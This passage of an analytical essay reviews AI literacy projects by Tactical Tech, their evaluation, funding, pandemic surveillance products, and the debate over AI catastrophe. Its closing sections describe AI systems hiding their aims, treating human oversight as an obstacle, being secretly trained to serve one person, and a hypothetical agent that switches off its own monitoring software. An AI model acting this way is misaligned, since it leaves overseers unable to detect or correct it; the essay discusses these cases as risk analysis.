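The surveys are too weak to support that conclusion. About half of those who answered the first questionnaire did not answer the second, and this alone could produce an improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,500 people answer the first questionnaire. Of the 500 who follow the news about AI, 60% know that image generators can be biased, compared with 30% of the other 1,000, so 40% know it overall. If 400 people from each group answer the second questionnaire and nobody has learned anything, the share who know rises to 45%.

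Visitors could also do well on some questions just by being suspicious. They had to say which kinds of scam AI could make worse, and IFLA treated more "yes" answers as progress, so somebody who ticked everything would have done very well. The questions on harassment were a better test because they mixed true and false statements. Visitors' answers to these barely changed, although more people learned that relatives can be harassers. Most visitors had got most of these questions right the first time, which left less room for improvement.

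A fairer test would have taken little extra work. Italian libraries reused the printed materials, shipping them from one city to the next. They could have given the same questionnaire to people at a library still waiting for its posters and compared their answers with those of visitors to the exhibition. It would also have helped if someone other than the exhibition's designers had run the survey. The OECD's *The Opportunities and the Challenges* calls for monitoring of literacy programmes in general, and the OECD plans to test students' media and AI literacy in its international PISA assessment in 2029.

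### Whether AI literacy changes what people do

Research on AI literacy gives some support to Hankey's emphasis on understanding. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared people's knowledge of AI with their willingness to use it, across six studies and data from several countries. People who knew less tended to think AI less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, but they were generally keener to use it, largely because it seemed magical to them. The evidence is mostly correlational, so it doesn't prove that teaching people about AI would make them more careful.

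Knowing about AI can also make people overconfident, much as Tuszynski saw in his workshops. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 problems from the American law-school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The study measured AI literacy with a questionnaire on general and technical knowledge, whereas Hankey wants people to ask who runs a system and why. But a course that teaches only how the technology works could make people overconfident in the same way.

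The evidence is better for the narrower skill of telling fake images from real ones. In *Digital Literacy Interventions Can Boost Humans in Discerning Deepfakes*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to no training or to one of several kinds, including written tips, a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how AI makes the images. The best training improved this skill by up to 13 percentage points, and people went on trusting real images. Tips about visible flaws go out of date, though. *Stereotype Machines* had to drop pictures with overlapping limbs because newer generators seldom produce them.

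None of these studies measured whether people then complained to a company, joined a campaign or voted differently. Hankey's argument depends most on these effects, since she wants people to hold companies and governments to account.

People can worry about AI without understanding it. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults that covered both. Asked about AI's growing role in daily life, 38% were more concerned than excited and 15% were more excited than concerned. Asked to identify AI in six everyday uses, only 30% got all six right. Pew did the survey just after ChatGPT's release, so people may do better now. Still, the worry mainly shows that there is an audience for teaching about AI, and that audience may need lessons more than further warnings.

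### When suspicion goes too far

Warnings about fakes can make people doubt true information too. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

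A lesson that makes people doubt both true and false stories can leave them misjudging more stories overall, even if they get better at telling the two apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones. Before the lesson she believes 70% of the true stories and 40% of the false, so she judges 69.5 of the 100 correctly. Afterwards she believes 65% of the true and 30% of the false. The gap between those rates has widened from 30 points to 35, but she now judges only about 65 stories correctly, because nearly everything she reads is true. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made the general point in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?* (2022). It applies less to scams, where one mistake can cost somebody their savings and ignoring a genuine message usually does little harm.

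Hankey is alert to this danger. She told Willenbrock that people who are overly negative and suspicious about technology cannot engage with its real problems any better than enthusiasts can, and she called for a "complicated middle ground". The subtitle of "Supercharged by AI", "Synthetic and out of control", does not reflect that middle ground. Tallinn University Academic Library (2024), in *Exhibition “Amplified by AI”*, advertised it as a look at AI's darker sides. Librarians told IFLA that many teenagers had heard so many talks on AI safety that they doubted the harm was serious. The deepfake experiment suggests that it may help to have people practise on real examples as well as fakes and tell them when they have wrongly rejected a real one.

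### Understanding without power

Another worry is that literacy programmes treat the public's ignorance as the problem, which leaves the public to fix it and lets companies carry on as before. Companies have noticed this advantage. 404 Media reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft backed a US Senate bill to fund AI literacy in schools. Hankey anticipated the objection, telling Willenbrock that AI literacy cannot simply be offloaded onto users and that governments, public institutions and researchers must take responsibility, although they are not yet AI-literate either. Her answer defends her own position but only partly defends the Data Detox Kit, since most of the kit's advice is about what readers can do for themselves.

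People may also understand a system and still have no alternative to it. The Syrian refugees could not refuse an iris scan, and farmers who object to how Bayer uses pooled data can only stop uploading it. Hankey says that phones are often essential for young people in difficult situations, who may depend on them to escape poverty or injustice. Telling them to use less technology would be poor advice. In *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs*, McElroy proposes that librarians also teach people how not to use AI tools. That works for a student choosing whether to write an essay with a chatbot, but not for a job applicant whom an employer screens with AI.

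The best reply is that knowledge is more useful to groups and institutions than to individuals. England's pupils could not opt out of the grading model, but together they got rid of it. IFLA reports a smaller effect in many libraries, where the exhibition led staff to discuss their own AI policies. A library can refuse to buy a product or set conditions for buying it, and its decision covers everyone who uses the building. Counting such decisions in future evaluations would be more informative than asking visitors how confident they feel.

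### Google's money

Tactical Tech's *Supercharged by AI* (2024) credits the European Media and Information Fund, managed by Portugal's Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, with paying for the exhibition. Google provided the fund's initial money, promising €25 million over five years when it launched in 2021. Google, one of Hankey and Tuszynski's main corporate targets, therefore indirectly helped pay for Tactical Tech's work. Mozilla also supported The Glass Room, and most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

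The foundation ran the fund at arm's length, and there is no sign that Google interfered with the exhibition. The funding may have had a subtler influence on the choice of subjects. The grant came from a call for projects on media and information literacy, and the exhibition concentrates on scammers, harassers, political campaigns and biased pictures. "Hello AI!", which has other supporters, deals more directly with Big Tech's power. But the exhibition would probably have been much the same if someone else had funded a call on media literacy, and the Glass Room criticised Google's parent company by name despite Mozilla's support.

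Tactical Tech's announcement names the fund and the foundation but not Google, the source of the money, although the people it was inviting were supposed to learn to ask who is behind the things they see. This omission is harder to justify than taking the money, which is defensible because few funders will pay for posters in 63 libraries.

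## Crisis, catastrophe and the debate on AI risk

People find it hardest to ask who is behind a technology when they are frightened and want immediate action. Hankey and Tuszynski had already proposed an art project on AI and crisis when the Covid-19 pandemic began. In the summer of 2020 they published *Technologies of Hope*, an online catalogue of 100 products that companies promoted as answers to the virus. One of these companies, Volan, used the slogan "Data is the Vaccine". Hankey and Tuszynski made the catalogue during a residency with Onassis Stegi, a cultural centre in Athens, partly with European Union funding.

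Hankey described how fear affects judgement in an interview with the curator Daphne Dragona about the project. She said that in times of bad news, companies sell technology as the good news. Someone who installs an app feels that they are doing something, and a politician can sign a million-dollar contract. She called the result "collaborative consent in the face of fear". In a crisis, people give up their data for safety, which is much harder to turn down than the comfort offered in the bribe that she and Tuszynski borrowed from Mumford.

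### A hundred products for one virus

Dragona said they had found about 200 technologies. Hankey said they tried to choose one example of each approach, so a single heat camera for scanning crowds might represent 20 or 30 companies selling much the same thing. The catalogue therefore shows the range of products on offer but not how common each was. Dragona noted that it sorted the products by four kinds of "intelligence": ambient, biometric, behavioural and mobility. These refer roughly to the information a product gathers about surroundings, bodies, conduct and movement. A later version, *Technologies of Hope & Fear*, used the categories observing, sensing, mitigating and modifying, according to Tactical Tech's announcement of an honorary mention at the Prix Ars Electronica (2021).

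Few of the products were new. Hankey and Tuszynski call it a "pandemic pivot" when a company repackages something it already sells. Makers of house-arrest equipment offered it for quarantine, and firms that normally track criminal rings or terrorists began tracing infected people. Hankey said the pair's main concern was less the technologies than who was operating them, on what grounds, and "with what exceptions and privileges".

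She also said that how the companies presented their products mattered at least as much as whether the products worked. The project's website, The Glass Room's *100 Pandemic Technologies*, likewise treats the products as evidence of faith in data, whether or not they work. That makes sense for an archive of what people imagined in 2020, but it is a poor guide to what a government should have bought. A heat camera, for example, misses the many infected people who have no fever, which is a good reason not to buy one, whoever operates it.

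### What happened to the emergency powers

Hankey made the political argument more fully in two pieces of her own. In *The Behavioral Data Debate We Need*, a column for Project Syndicate in June 2020, she described how South Korea linked phone locations with travel histories, health data, police camera footage and records from dozens of credit-card companies. This reportedly cut contact tracing time from a day to ten minutes. The authorities also texted infected people's movements to other residents, revealing visits to gay clubs and short-stay hotels. She argued that governments could do such things almost overnight because the infrastructure for collecting the data already existed.

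A month later, in *The Behavioural Surveillance Dilemma* (2020), an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, she warned that emergency powers had often overridden normal safeguards. She also feared that these powers would last, as the surveillance powers governments took after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had. But she granted that both the advocates and the critics of tracking had a valid case, since nobody wants to live under the threat of a pandemic or lose their freedoms for good.

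Her worry about exceptions proved well founded. Singapore's government had said it would use data from its tracing app only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it too. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than 1,300 people by turning their health codes red, to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. Her fear of permanence has proved less justified, at least for the apps, since Britain, Germany and Singapore all retired theirs in 2023.

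The apps also suggest that Hankey drew too sharp a line between a system and its operator. Singapore's health ministry held a key that could turn the codes exchanged by phones back into phone numbers. In Apple and Google's system, each phone checked whether it had been near an infected person's phone, so a health ministry had no central list of contacts to give to the police, even if the law allowed it. The design limited what a bad operator could do, which is consistent with Winner's view of technology. The system also supports Hankey's warning about new centres of power, because Apple and Google set the terms on which elected governments could use the phones. Britain tried to build a centralised app and gave up in June 2020, partly because it worked badly on iPhones.

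Hankey and Tuszynski returned to the subject with "Everything Will Be Fine", an open-air exhibition in Berlin in the summer of 2022. It displayed 20 objects and was free and open at all hours, according to Kulturstiftung des Bundes, Germany's federal arts foundation. According to Tactical Tech, people see digital technology both as a solution to crises and as a root cause of them.

Hankey has also given a talk called "AI, Catastrophe and the Human". Tactical Tech lists it as being for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the workshop "AI Visions and Narratives", which the University of Cambridge organised with the Technische Universität Berlin. The listing has no date or summary, so it doesn't show what she argued. Hankey has no known public position on whether AI could cause human extinction, on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) or on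 a pause in AI development.

### What the AI-risk debate is about

People who fear a catastrophe from AI worry mainly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do great harm, for instance in war or by developing a biological weapon. Loss of control means the AI itself acting in ways that nobody can stop. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, treats loss of control as the scenario most directly linked to extinction.

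The argument that people could lose control of AI starts from how developers train it. They cannot write down everything they want, so they reward behaviour that looks right. The system may learn an aim that matches theirs in training but differs elsewhere. If it plans well enough, it may treat human oversight as an obstacle, because people who notice the difference could switch it off. It could then do enormous damage without any hatred of people. For this to end in catastrophe, the system would also have to pursue its aim persistently, hide it from its developers and be able to defeat their attempts to stop it. Much of the disagreement is about how likely those conditions are.

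Oldenburg and Papyshev compare this view with two others in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). They examined one manifesto from each camp, so their findings apply more to those texts than to the wider movements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that whoever controls a superintelligent AI would hold great power only briefly before it passed to the AI itself. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed up AI development and sees regulators as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, and defends the right to refuse harmful systems even when they can be built.

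Hankey and Tuszynski, who ended their 2017 essay by asking when to say no, are closest to DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three camps for treating AI's path as more or less fixed. They say that believers in extinction risk tend to favour centralised control by experts, and that some critical scholars think the harms are too deep-rooted for reform to help. The second criticism does not fit Hankey and Tuszynski, who recommend lawsuits and better training for designers.

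### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics of the technology industry complain that warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

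The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought these immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so one would expect three or four to pass the usual one-in-twenty threshold by chance. After a correction for this, the result was borderline. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The figures Hoes and Gilardi report make a true fall of more than about 0.2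 points in that experiment unlikely.

The experiments are good evidence of what readers think just after seeing some headlines, but much weaker evidence of how institutions behave. A reader can worry about two things at once, while parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the effect on agendas, funding and regulation remains an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) comes closer to an answer. It finds that attention to current harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This counts against the complaint that such talk distracts from present harms, but attention to AI of every kind has grown, and nobody can observe how much attention present harms would have received without talk of extinction.

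Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking instead about harms to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages move people to act. If they are right, even someone whose main fear is extinction should want the public to hear about the harms that concern Hankey.

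### Arguments about power within the AI-risk debate

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe make arguments that closely resemble Hankey's. She has not drawn these parallels herself, so they are an interpretation.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made one such argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work, governments and companies need people less and have less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any machine rebelling, through steps that each look sensible to whoever takes them. A company replaces its staff because a competitor has done so, and a government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies. By the time most people want to object, they may have little bargaining power left.

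States that live on oil money offer a rough test. Some have neglected their citizens, whose taxes they hardly need, but Norway has not, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that the outcome depends a lot on institutions, which Hankey would examine. The comparison is only partial, because even an oil state needs people to run its schools and army.

A second argument is that smaller harms can build up to a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a powerful AI causes suddenly, from an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that existing systems could affect the danger from other existential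 risks. On this view, the harms Hankey catalogues could contribute to the catastrophe. The weakness of the argument is that almost any social problem could count as a step towards collapse. To make it useful, its proponents have to identify which harms accumulate and which ones societies repair as they go.

The AI risk argument closest to Hankey's is about seizing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone taking over a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 100 people, each of whom would independently obey with 95% probability. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real plots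 can survive some refusals, and people's decisions influence one another, so the true change could be much smaller or larger.

Hankey and these writers agree that who decides matters a great deal. Even Malo Bourgon of MIRI treats concentrated power as a concern separate from extinction. But on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he also questioned whether it makes sense to say that anybody could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, it would make very little difference who owned it.

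Hankey's published argument differs from theirs on this point. She told Dragona that people underestimate how biased technology is, but in her examples the harm comes from what its makers and operators want or overlook. She does not discuss a system that works against its own operator, so her argument does not require research on how to prevent that.

The argument about coups shows why someone with Hankey's concerns might need such research anyway. Davidson and his colleagues worry that a developer could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. To answer Tehranian's question of who benefits, somebody would then have to test the model or examine its inner workings. Asking who funded it or reading its code would not expose the deception, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

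### When an agent weakens its own monitoring

A hypothetical example shows how an AI system might work against its operator. A company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to make its computers run faster. The agent finds that the software monitoring it slows the computers down, so it turns some of that software off.

Tehranian's questions would not explain this. The company paid for the agent, used it and wanted the monitoring to work. A cooperative or a public agency that gave the same agent the same instruction could have the same trouble. A fault that weakens monitoring is worse than most because it also makes later faults harder to notice, though it may otherwise be as ordinary as other unintended behavior in software. An invented case cannot show how often such faults happen. To fix this one, engineers would have to find out why it happened, whatever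 anyone thought of the company.

A political account would still explain part of the case. The company chose to use an agent that could weaken its monitoring, and it would also choose whether to tell the public. Unless the law requires disclosure, regulators who depend on companies to report such failures will hear about them only when the companies choose to report them.

### When a system does as it is told

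A purely technical account leaves out cases like the one in Zhengzhou, where officials used health codes to stop a protest. The codes did what the officials wanted, and a more reliable system would have served them just as well. Health codes are far simpler than the AI that worries MIRI, but a government could misuse an obedient AI model in the same way.

Better alignment alone would not prevent that. Even if engineers could make a model follow instructions perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whose instructions it should follow and who may use it. Hankey's concern about the grounds on which people operate a system, and the exceptions they allow themselves, applies to that decision.

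Her concern is compatible with governments having some power over AI. If a model were dangerous, somebody would need to be able to stop it quickly, and people who fear losing control of AI have good reason to want that. MIRI goes further and calls for an internationally coordinated "off switch" for AI development. Such a switch would concentrate a great deal of power, so its supporters need to say who would control it, on what grounds they could use it and who could overrule them.
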